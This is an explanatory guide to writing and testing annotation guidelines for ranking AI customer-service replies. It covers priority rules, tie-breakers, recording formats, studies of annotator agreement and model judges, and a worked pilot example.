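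When a customer has expressed a feeling or described what the problem has spoiled, and both replies offer the same remedies, annotators should prefer the reply that acknowledges what the customer said. This rule applies to a message like "It was for my son's birthday", but not to "This is order 4417". We want the customer to know that someone read the whole message, and we aren't trying to make replies longer.

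Under this rule, annotators rank reply B above reply A for the parent. The rule doesn't cover reply C, which offers fewer remedies, so annotators have to apply a helpfulness rule to it first. The calm customer's case doesn't meet the condition, so annotators choose A under a brevity rule.

The boundary is based on the customer's words because annotators can misread a mood. An annotator would have to guess whether Potteiger's polite customer with the double-charged donation was "upset", but could easily check whether the message described a loss.

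A guideline that depends on whether the customer is upset, whether the company is at fault and whether the policy allows the request has to cover eight situations. Eight separate rules would be tedious to write and hard for annotators to remember. It is easier to write one rule for each condition and say which comes first when two apply. For example, when a customer is upset and the policy forbids the request, the policy rule should come first.

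OpenAI's 2025 specification asked for longer answers to complicated subjects, requests for step-by-step advice and matters that need sensitivity, and for shorter ones to simple factual questions and casual chat. A separate section lists, without ranking them, reasons for longer responses, such as giving users something they can use at once, and reasons for shorter ones, such as not wasting their time. It is more definite about apologies, which should appear "just once per context". A shop could adopt that rule as it stands, and reply B would comply, since it apologises only once and uses its other sentences for sympathy.

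Those rules are no longer current. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganises the specification around five values and aims for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Citing the changelog, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences more closely.

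*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes care, one of the five values, as including attention to people's circumstances, respect for social and professional norms, and work that people can rely on. Under that definition, a considerate but incomplete reply and a complete but cold one each show part of care, so naming the value doesn't settle which reply is better.

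OpenAI has good reasons to leave more to judgment, since its assistant serves people with very different tastes who can say what they want. A shop's annotators, however, have to label a fixed pair and can't ask the customer, and their labels are useful only if all the annotators apply a similar standard. OpenAI itself made a strong case for written tradeoffs seven months before the update. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that greater intelligence doesn't tell a model which tradeoffs to make when values are at stake. It also reports that staff could often reach real consensus once they had written the tradeoffs down precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete.

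### Tie-breakers

A tie-breaker chooses between replies that the main rule leaves tied, and its effect depends on the rules applied before it. With equal weights, the scores at the start of this section add up to 11 for A, 12 for B and 12 for C. The tie-breaker "choose the shorter reply" would then select C, which is incomplete, while "choose the more helpful reply" would select B. If a completeness gate came first, it would already have removed C, and a preference for brevity could not make an incomplete reply win.

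> If both replies pass the same checks, choose the one with less text that the customer wouldn't miss. If there is no clear difference, mark a tie.

A tie-breaker is easy to apply and stops annotators from relying on taste when the replies are close. But a tired annotator may use it too early, deciding that two replies are "about the same" and picking the shorter one without looking for a missing remedy. An "about the same" standard also brings back the cycles, because small differences that annotators ignore one at a time can add up to one too large to ignore. The wording above avoids both problems by requiring both replies to have the same results on the checks before the tie-breaker applies.

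Annotators can misuse the tie label in a similar way. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative ideas for images, allows a tie only if neither response is a stable winner for reasons the annotator can explain. Both may be similarly strong or weak, or their advantages may cancel out. If one response has a clear advantage, annotators may not mark a tie just because they are unsure. They also may not pick a winner by counting checklist items. That rule suits a study of creativity, where a checklist can only hint at quality, but it would be a mistake for the shop's completeness check, whose purpose is to count the remedies.

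### Discretion with a written reason

No set of rules will cover every pair, and the high rates of indifference that Buyl and colleagues found suggest that the gaps can be large. A guideline can leave these pairs to the annotator on condition that they explain the choice:

> If you can't decide using the rules, choose the reply you would defend to this customer. Complete this sentence: "I chose ___ because ___ matters more here than ___, since the customer ___."

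The blanks make the annotator name both sides of the tradeoff and connect them to the message. "Reply B is better and more caring" wouldn't fit. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge other models' responses, bans vague rationales, text copied from the responses, and text written by AI. Its annotators judge five criteria independently and write two or three sentences on each, or 10 to 15 sentences per pair. That may be worth the effort for a benchmark, but a team that needs thousands of labels should ask for a reason only when the rules don't settle the choice.

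*PrivacyAlign* (2026) applies this method to a conflict between privacy and completeness. Annotators compare two responses from an AI agent and tick a box for each one that leaks sensitive information or misses relevant information. They then choose between the responses on a five-point scale, or mark the pair as unsure, and explain their choice in their own words. They see an AI-written comparison only after submitting their answers, so it can't influence their first answer. A language model later audits the explanations. It gives the best score to those that are specific and explicit about the tradeoff, and checks whether each explanation supports the response the annotator chose.

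Such an audit can catch a careless label, but it can't make annotators agree. One annotator may pick reply A for its quick remedy, while another picks reply B for acknowledging the birthday. Both can give specific reasons that match their labels, but the labels still conflict. An annotator may also have chosen on instinct and found the reason afterwards. Written reasons are most useful to the person who maintains the guideline, because a reason that keeps coming up probably needs its own rule.

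### A one-page set of rules

The shop's rules can combine these forms. The checks for false statements and forbidden promises should be gates, because no amount of kindness makes up for either. The remaining checks go in priority order, the shorter reply wins ties, and annotators use their discretion in any cases left. The rules don't use weights, because the example showed how easily weights let an incomplete reply win.

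Warmth and truth can conflict, as when an assistant reassures a parent that a present will arrive in time without knowing whether it will. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI called honesty "a good value, but not a complete decision procedure" and used this conflict to show what a rule should add. Its rule is that the assistant should be polite without telling white lies. The shop needs the same rule, because a customer who relies on a comforting guess about a delivery date can miss the chance to buy the present elsewhere.

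The page also needs examples of hard choices. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the examples in the October 2026 specification because several considerations favour the same answer, so readers don't learn what to do in difficult cases. An example that compared a rude, false reply with a kind, true one would have the same fault. In each case below, the losing reply is better than the winner in at least one way.

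To choose between two replies, annotators should read the customer's message, the order record and the policy, then apply the following tests in order and stop at the first one that separates the replies. The first test is whether each reply is true and allowed. Annotators should set aside a reply that states something false or promises something the policy doesn't allow, and reject both if both do. The second test is completeness, and the better reply is the one with fewer unanswered questions, omitted permitted remedies and missing next steps. The third test applies only if the customer has expressed a feeling or described a loss, and it favors a reply that acknowledges this over one that ignores or dismisses it. One sentence of acknowledgement is enough, and more gets no extra credit. The fourth test favors the reply with less text that the customer wouldn't miss, not counting required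 notices or one fitting acknowledgement. If the replies are still level, annotators should mark a tie if they see no real difference. If they see a difference that the tests don't cover, they should choose a reply and write one sentence naming what they weighed. Annotators who think a test's result would serve the customer badly should follow it anyway and leave a note.

| Case | Replies | Choose | Reason |
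|---|---|---|---|
| Upset customer: the parent with the missing birthday present | A and B | B | Both are complete, but only B acknowledges the birthday (step 3). A is much shorter, but brevity comes later. |
| Upset customer, with a remedy missing | A and C | A | C is kinder, but it leaves out the refund (step 2). |
| Calm customer: "Second order missing. What are my options?" | A and a version of B without the birthday | A | The customer has expressed no feeling and described no further loss, so step 3 doesn't apply. A has nothing to cut (step 4). |
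| Wrong but warm: the order record shows that no replacement has left the warehouse | A and "I'm so sorry about the birthday present. A new one is on its way and will arrive tomorrow." | A | The warm reply is false, and the parent may rely on it (step 1). |
| Promise beyond policy: the customer can have a refund or a replacement, but not both | A and "I'm sorry about the birthday present. We'll refund you and send a replacement too." | A | The parent would prefer the other reply, but the shop won't keep the promise (step 1). |

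## Choosing how annotators record their judgments

After an annotator applies the one-page rules, the form can record the result as one overall choice, an overall choice with a strength such as "slightly better", a score for each dimension, or answers to a weighted rubric. These formats don't all produce the same winner for replies A and B, one of which is more empathetic and the other more concise.

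| Format | What the annotator records | Result | Who makes the tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall choice | "B" | B wins | The annotator, using the rules |
| Overall choice with a strength | "B is slightly better" | B wins | The annotator, using the rules |
| A score for each dimension (helpfulness, empathy, conciseness) | A: 5, 1, 5. B: 5, 3, 1 | A wins by 4.0 to 3.5 at weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 | A formula, afterwards |
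| Weighted rubric: replacement offered (3 points), refund offered (3), loss acknowledged (2), nothing to cut (2) | A fails only on the loss. B fails only on cutting. | 8 points each | Whoever set the weights |

A single choice between responses A and B is quick to make, and a Bradley-Terry model can use it directly. But the label "B" doesn't show whether the annotator considered A's brevity or didn't notice it. If the company later decides that brevity matters more, it has to pay annotators to judge the pair again.

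Dimension scores record the conflict, with A four levels ahead on conciseness and B two levels ahead on empathy. The team can change the formula without collecting new labels, or apply the priority order to the scores, which makes B the winner. However, each pair requires six judgments instead of one, and each judgment depends on how the annotator interprets the levels.

The rubric's answers are the easiest to check against the text, but they are coarse. Reply B loses 2 points for 46 unnecessary words and would lose the same 2 points for one unnecessary clause. Adding a point to either of the last two weights would break the tie, so the person who writes the rubric decides the tradeoff before seeing the replies.

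A team can also estimate weights from the choices people make. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this for personalised chatbot answers. A language model scored the differences between two responses on a dozen features, such as relevance and number of headings, and a logistic regression found the weights that best predicted people's choices:

P(X preferred to Y) = sigmoid(b + w_1 × d_1 + w_2 × d_2 + …), where each d is the difference between X and Y on one feature.

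The fitted model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked directly. A shop could use helpfulness, empathy and conciseness as the features. An empathy weight near zero would suggest that annotators are skipping the test for acknowledgement. But because the weights describe what annotators do, they would also reflect any preference for long replies.

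### Comparisons and rubrics in legal work

The most direct test of overall choices against rubrics is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. These levels gave the answers an intended order that didn't depend on either judging method. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with a rubric written by legal experts, or compared those answers in all three possible pairs. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

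| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that put the better answer first (rubric ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The pooled comparisons reach 0.908 because many individual mistakes cancel out. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison were right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. A team that buys only one label per pair should expect accuracy closer to 66.9%.

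To rank two answers with a rubric, an annotator has to score both, which takes roughly 9.5 minutes, or five times as long as one comparison.

The rubrics did poorly mainly because their criteria rarely separated the answers. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time. Removing the points deducted for faults made little difference to the lawyers' results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might do better, so the 0.150 applies only to these rubrics.

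The comparisons' success may partly reflect answer length. The instructions to write better answers also produced longer ones, and the longer answer was the intended winner in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

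To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is everything else, then

70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3 points above chance, with an uncertainty range of about 44% to 94%. This share can't all be attributed to bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs, and the regenerated answers may have changed in more than length.

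For a company that wants short replies, the second experiment matters more than the first. In the original pairs, a preference for length would have led lawyers to the intended winner. When the weaker answer was the longer one, they chose it more often than not. The same preference would lead annotators to the wrong choice between two complete service replies, because the shorter is usually the intended winner. Nobody tested whether a written brevity rule would have prevented the lawyers' mistake. Until someone does, a company could have annotators strike out what the customer wouldn't miss before they choose.

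Law differs from customer service in other ways too. Some of the legal answers differed in length by more than 3,000 words, and lawyers may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgment without being able to list its parts. Annotators using a checklist for a missing parcel would need to look for only two remedies, and would probably notice reply C's omission more reliably than if they made a hurried overall choice. The legal study also raised or lowered all six qualities together, so the lawyers seldom had to weigh one against another. In a follow-up with mixed qualities, comparisons still beat rubrics by 58% to 45%, but the only judge was GPT-5.4.

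### Ratings and preferences for the same replies

A project can collect judgments in more than one format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added preferences to the HelpSteer2 ratings. After rating each response on helpfulness and four other qualities, annotators recorded a preference and a reason in the format used in HelpSteer3-Preference.

The two records mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of pairs. A team with only helpfulness ratings would have treated the responses in those pairs as equal, as it would replies A and B.

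The annotators' raw preferences reached a weighted kappa of 0.489. This rose to 0.878 after outlying labels and contested pairs were removed, using the same filtering as HelpSteer3-Preference. Selecting labels because they agree necessarily raises agreement, so 0.878 measures agreement in the remaining data and is weak evidence of how well the annotators shared a standard.

The researchers also used RewardBench, a public test in which a model picks the better of two responses, to compare reward models trained on each format.

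| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with their strength | 93.7 |

These are small differences on one general test, but they suggest that strength is worth recording. In the second row, the training loss for each pair is

loss = −m × ln(sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)), where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

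A "much better" label thus counts as much as three "slightly better" labels for the same pair. Annotators need a shared definition of each grade, or those who tend to use strong words will have more influence. The HelpSteer2-Preference guideline allowed "slightly better" only when both responses were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. A shop could base the grade on the test that decided the pair, using "much better" for truth and policy, "better" for completeness, and "slightly better" for acknowledgement and brevity.

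With that scale, the team should keep slight preferences, because discarding them would remove every pair decided by empathy or conciseness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did discard them, training and testing its model only on "much better" pairs, because people repeated their slight preferences unreliably.

### How annotators read the two replies

All four formats assume that annotators have read both replies. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) checked whether annotators did so by blurring the text, so that they had to move the mouse over words to read them. Their PreferRead dataset covers 1,000 pairs of general chatbot responses, with three annotators for each pair.

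Annotators often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. They reread something in 54% of trials, and returned to the response they chose (38.4%) more often than to the one they rejected (25.4%). The rereading looks more like confirming a decision than testing it, though the data can't show whether rejecting a response led people to stop reading it or the reverse.

Annotators with this habit may miss the remedies at the end of reply B, as an impatient parent might. They may also fail to notice that reply C omits the refund, since they can only be sure of this by reading to the end. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. A shop can use its completeness check for this by having annotators tick a box for each remedy a reply offers before they choose.

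Agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25). Annotators who reread were more likely to agree, while those who switched back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree. The share of words they read was not clearly related to agreement. A team could send pairs to a second annotator when the first switched between responses often, but a reading record alone is a poor reason to reject a label. Mouse tracking slowed people down, so annotators working without it may read somewhat differently.

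De Langis and colleagues randomly placed responses on the left or right and found no preference for either position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the order or from stronger models having written more of the second responses. Randomising the order for each pair prevents that confusion. Annotators should also know that the order is random. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) instructs them not to assume that "A" is the same model from one row to the next.

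### Ties and unacceptable pairs

HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option because its designers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of calling a tie. But a forced choice adds a random label to the training data when two responses are equally good, as in an example in *Amulet* (2025) where annotators had to choose between "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!"

A tie doesn't prove that two replies are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that Arena voters called more ties when the two models were closely matched. But *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted ties better than the closeness of the models' ratings did. The one-page rules distinguish a tie from a difference that the tests don't cover, so the shop's form should have a separate box for each.

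Teams should report ties even if they exclude them from training. When *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counted each tie as half a vote for each side instead of dropping it, the number of judgments needed to detect a small difference between models rose from 186 to 300.

Annotators also need a way to reject both replies. Suppose both promise the parent a refund and a replacement, which the shop forbids, but one is kinder. If annotators have to choose, the kinder reply enters the training data as a preferred response. In the HelpSteer3 guidelines, Wang and colleagues restrict "Neither response is valid" to pairs in which both responses score 1 or 2 for helpfulness, so annotators can't use it to avoid hard choices. The shop can restrict it to pairs in which both replies fail the test for truth and policy. "Can't judge" should be a separate option. *Learning When to Trust via Selective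 Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines it with "both bad", which makes it impossible to tell whether the replies were false or the annotator had no order record to check them against.

Rejection rates can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million Arena votes on models that hadn't changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones had. However, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

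Arena voters had no written standard, so answers to a test as specific as "promises something the policy forbids" should drift less than their votes did. But a score for empathy could easily drift as annotators get used to better replies. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the trend for one model by using votes on other unchanged models from the same months. A shop can do something similar by mixing the same few dozen old replies into each month's work. A drop in those replies' scores would mean the annotators are scoring more harshly than before.

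### Written reasons

Writing reasons takes annotators time, and the reasons add little as training data. When Wang and colleagues trained models to write out an annotator's reasoning as well as the choice, the models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for models trained on the choice alone. The dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure, so a more structured set might do better.

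Reasons are more useful for checking whether annotators follow the guideline. HelpSteer2-Preference used a language model to classify its annotators' reasons, and only 0.5% discussed how empathetic the responses were. That fits its guideline, which ranked instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity but left out empathy. If a shop's guideline covered acknowledgement and its annotators mentioned it that rarely when judging responses to upset customers, they would be ignoring part of the guideline. For a sample of pairs, it is reasonable to collect reasons in the HelpSteer3 format, which is 10 to 50 words with no vague statements.

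### When a model can apply the guideline

A language model can take over judging the criteria on which people already agree, provided its judgments match theirs on the shop's own replies. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a model's agreement with people varies by criterion. Three people and a model answered the same yes-or-no checklists about responses from chatbots, some of which had been given a role, such as a cardiologist. Overall kappa between the model and each person was 0.693, 0.596 and 0.700, compared with 0.619 among the people.

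| Criterion | Kappa between the model and each of the three people |
|---|---|
| Expert depth of content | 0.755, 0.784, 0.763 |
| Completeness of procedures and documents | 0.728, 0.727, 0.784 |
| Fidelity to the assigned role | 0.828, 0.770, 0.765 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.360, 0.383, 0.544 |
| Consistent style across turns | 0.514, 0.064, 0.252 |

People also agreed poorly with each other on tone and consistency, so the model was not the only source of disagreement. Agreement was high on fidelity to a role, even though that is also a matter of style. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned role gave people and the model something explicit to check against. By the same reasoning, a model should do better with "Does the reply acknowledge the birthday?" than with "Is the reply warm?", though the study did not cover customer service.

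Other evidence is more favourable to models on empathy. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), GPT-4o's empathy scores correlated at 0.652 with the average scores of three trained people using the same rubric. This fits the empathic-communication study, in which a model's judgments were closer to those of experts than crowd workers' judgments were. A good rubric and trained people to compare with seem to matter more than whether the criterion concerns feelings.

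Model judges can be too generous even when the criteria are explicit. In *ResearchQA* (2025), experts marked 12.3% of rubric items as completely covered by an answer, while GPT-4.1-mini marked 26.0%. A judge that generous could give reply C full marks for completeness. Model judges can also record fewer ties than people do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people called two dialogues about the same in 22% of ratings, while two model judges did so in 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A shop can show the model each pair in both orders and record a tie if the model picks a different reply each time.

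*AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. The test repeatedly draws a group of human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and compares agreement with and without the swap. It supports the replacement if agreement is not meaningfully worse with the model. About 100 items are often enough. But a model that shares the annotators' mistakes will also pass, so the items should include padded replies and replies that are missing a remedy, and a supervisor should check their labels.

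### A format for each purpose

For training data, the shop should have annotators use the priority rules to choose the better response overall and record how strongly they prefer it. This produces the preference pairs needed to train reward models, and it means a person who can see the customer's message settles the conflict between empathy and conciseness. Because of the legal study's results on length, annotators should complete the remedy boxes and strike out unnecessary text before they choose.

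Dimension scores are better when the team wants to know why an assistant's replies are getting worse. If conciseness falls while empathy holds steady, the replies need a different fix than if both fall. Scoring each dimension takes longer per reply, but a few hundred replies a month would be enough to show a large change, so the total time is manageable.

An auditor has to convince someone who wasn't there, such as a manager or a regulator. A yes-or-no rubric suits an audit because the auditor can check every answer against the reply, the order record and the policy. The auditor should report failures on each item separately instead of adding up points.

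| Purpose | Format | Also record | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Overall choice with a strength | Ties, pairs with no acceptable reply, and a reason when the rules don't settle the choice | People, with a model checking remedies once it has passed a test |
| Diagnosis | A score for each dimension | The text the annotator would cut, and scores for the same old replies each month | People, or a model on dimensions where it matches them |
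| Audit | A yes-or-no rubric with no total | The words in the reply that support each answer | A model for the first pass, with people checking every failure and a random sample of passes |

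## Testing the guideline and revising it

Annotators can disagree about how to apply a guideline that seems clear to its writer. Before paying for thousands of labels, a team should have at least two annotators try the guideline on about 100 pairs, while the wording is still easy to change.

### The pilot, step by step

1. Choose pairs in which the dimensions conflict, such as a warm reply and a short one. Add a few in which one reply is plainly better, to catch carelessness.
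2. Have the annotators label every pair on their own, without discussing it.
3. Measure agreement for each type of conflict as well as overall.
4. Collect the annotators' reasons. They should write these as they label, because someone who knows that a colleague disagreed may write a defence instead.
5. Trace each disagreement to a sentence in the guideline. The annotators may have read one sentence in two ways, followed two sentences that conflict, or found no sentence that applied.
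6. Revise those sentences.
7. Retest the new version on pairs the annotators haven't seen.

Language models can help find difficult pairs. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three people classify texts from 14 political science studies, and recruited subject specialists for two of the studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. A shop could run several models over a few thousand pairs and pilot the pairs on which the models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues advise starting with a random sample, and a shop has an extra reason to do so, because models that all favour long replies won't disagree about those replies.

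For the fifth step, *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) suggests asking whether a disagreement comes from the task's design or from ambiguous instructions, and whether clearer instructions would settle it. If they wouldn't, the choice may depend on personal judgment. A shop that wants one service standard then has to make that judgment itself and write it down.

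### A worked example

The annotators and numbers in this example are invented. A shop's draft guideline contains this sentence:

> Prefer the reply that shows empathy without being too long.

Two annotators, Maya and Tom, label 100 pairs.

| | Tom chooses the first reply | Tom chooses the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maya chooses the first reply | 35 | 20 |
| Maya chooses the second reply | 15 | 30 |

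Maya and Tom agree on 65 pairs. Maya chooses the first reply 55 times and Tom chooses it 50 times, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.65 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

Their supervisor sorts the 35 disagreements. In 21, one reply is warmer and the other is shorter. Another 8 concern missing information. The last 6 are errors, in which Maya or Tom misread a reply and changed the label as soon as the supervisor pointed this out.

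Maya and Tom agreed on only half of the 42 pilot pairs that set warmth against brevity, the rate expected by chance. They agreed on 44 of the other 58 pairs, or 76%. Overall agreement was 65%, partly because the supervisor chose hard pairs. If warmth and brevity conflicted in only a tenth of the shop's ordinary work, Maya and Tom would agree on about 73% of it.

Their reasons show what went wrong. On pairs like replies A and B, Maya writes "acknowledges the birthday" and Tom writes "too long". Both are following the same sentence, which names two qualities without ranking them and sets no standard for "too long". The supervisor replaces it:

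> If both replies are complete and the customer has expressed a feeling or described a loss, choose the reply that acknowledges it, even if that reply is longer. One fitting sentence is enough, and further sympathy earns no credit. If both replies acknowledge it, or there is nothing to acknowledge, choose the reply with less text that the customer wouldn't miss if it were cut.

The one-page rules apply the third and fourth tests in this order, so Maya and Tom both have to choose reply B over reply A, whichever they personally prefer.

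The missing information needs a different fix. The draft already had a rule to prefer complete replies, but Tom was working from memory and had forgotten that the policy allows refunds, so the supervisor puts the permitted remedies on the screen beside each pair. The six errors don't need a new rule, because a longer guideline would give tired annotators more to overlook.

Maya and Tom then label 100 new pairs with the same mix of conflicts.

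| | Tom chooses the first reply | Tom chooses the second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maya chooses the first reply | 45 | 8 |
| Maya chooses the second reply | 8 | 39 |

The two annotators agree on 84 of the 100 pairs. Each chooses the first reply 53 times, so chance agreement is 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47, or about 0.50, and kappa is about 0.68.

| Type of disagreement | Old wording | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
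| Warmth against brevity | 21 | 6 |
| Missing information | 8 | 5 |
| Errors | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 16 |

Most of the improvement is in the type of pair that the new rule covers, which is a good sign that the rule helped. With 100 pairs in each round, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in kappa runs from about 0.1 to 0.6. With 25 pairs in each round, the same percentages would have been compatible with no improvement.

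Maya and Tom may also have improved because they had practised or talked to the supervisor. To find out, the shop can give the revised guideline to two annotators who took no part in the first round. If their kappa is also near 0.7, the written rule is enough. If it is much lower, Maya and Tom probably learned something in conversation that still has to go into the guideline.

### Experiments that change the wording

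Experiments that give separate groups of annotators the same items and vary only the guidelines seem to be rare. The clearest is the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines produced far more agreement than a short definition did. Annotators given the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts that divided annotators giving their personal opinions. They had apparently fallen back on their own views, as Maya and Tom did.

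Nakamura and colleagues compared two versions of a guideline for deciding whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. The revision had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. This is close to the rise in the invented example, but the annotators were the researchers themselves and classified the same 100 texts both times, so familiarity with the texts may account for some of the gain. Most of the newer language models also agreed better with the human annotators under the revised version, while two small, older ones did worse. A team that uses a cheap model as an annotator should therefore retest it after each revision.

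In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) gave edited instructions only to the models and compared their scores with human scores based on the original instructions. The edits included more context and examples of high, medium and low scores. For word choice in one set of student essays, the edits raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores from 0.45 to 0.55 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.51. Examples usually seem worth adding, but an edit that helps one annotator can hinder another.

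Small changes to a guideline's wording may not affect how annotators label. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared instructions for crowd workers who marked passages in short texts. Workers told to mark a "part" didn't mark more than those told to mark a "word", but explicit guidance to mark longer spans did change how much they marked. By analogy, replacing "concise" with "brief" in a service guideline probably won't change many labels, but an instruction to strike out what the customer wouldn't miss might.

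Many projects revise their guidelines between rounds and report that agreement rose. In *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three batches of 50 documents and discussed their disagreements after each batch, and the team revised the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 and then to 0.88. The annotators also had more practice and discussion with each batch, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the revised wording.

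Measuring agreement separately for each task gives better evidence of whether a revision helped. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) reports three pilot batches in which two annotators marked several features of each error. Agreement improved on every feature, but it improved most on which words to highlight, after the team had rewritten that section of the guideline. Practice alone would be less likely to produce the largest gain on the task whose instructions had been rewritten.

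Kappa can also fall after a sensible revision. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of findings from clinical trials, average kappa was 0.748 under the first version of the guideline and 0.738 under the second. The team still considered the changes crucial. The two versions covered abstracts from different collections, and one collection may have been harder, so a shop should keep the same mix of conflicts in each round. Otherwise, it may credit the revised guideline for a rise in kappa that came from an easier batch.

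### Training annotators

Annotators need practice before their labels count, even with a good guideline. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) tested a method for making a language model more empathetic and had three annotators rate its replies from 1 to 5. Before the main task, they calibrated on 75 items. Two annotators rated the items independently, then compared their disagreements with the third's reference ratings to settle what the ends of each scale meant.

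Agreement was higher afterwards. Chebrolu and colleagues measured it with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings match perfectly. It averaged 0.77 in the calibration round, 0.88 on 200 empathy items and 0.91 on 200 negotiation items. These figures are for the average of three people's ratings, so they are higher than kappa between two annotators would be. When annotators judged whether a reply's emotional intensity was proportionate, for example, the correlation was 0.92, but kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.73 to 0.75.

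That kappa is encouraging for a team whose definition of empathy includes proportion. But the study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the calibration round caused the rise. The empathy items also differed in kind from the calibration items, which came from the negotiation task. The reference rater was still one of the three annotators, and the other two may have partly learned that person's taste.

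The calibration round also showed that the annotators disagreed systematically about the plausibility of replies, and Chebrolu and colleagues left those questions out of the final scores. A shop can do the same with an inessential criterion that annotators still disagree on after a revision or two. For example, it could drop "sounds natural" but not "offers every permitted remedy".

After the practice round, a test on reference items can show which annotators are ready. Reference items are pairs of replies for which the guideline's owners have agreed in advance on the answer and the rule that decides it. They should include hard cases, such as reply C against reply A, where the kinder reply omits the refund, but not pairs on which the owners disagree.

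A short test will misjudge some annotators. Suppose a shop uses 20 reference items and sets the pass mark at 17. An annotator who gets 90% of such items right in the long run has an 87% chance of passing, and one who gets 70% right has an 11% chance. Retesting anyone who scores near the pass mark would correct some of these misjudgments. The supervisor should also look at which items annotators get wrong. If most annotators get the same item wrong, its agreed answer or the rule behind it probably needs review.

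### Quality control in HelpSteer3-Preference

The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset is an example of large-scale quality control, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. They could use a search engine to check facts but couldn't use a language model. Annotators for HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the series, had to complete a training course and pass trial assignments.

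The guideline ranks overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness, clarity, length, and the complexity of the language. Annotators may consider length only if the responses tie on everything above it. In one worked example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. A response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names the wrong team but gets those details right. The example shows annotators that they should weigh mistakes by importance instead of counting them, which the ranking alone wouldn't make clear.

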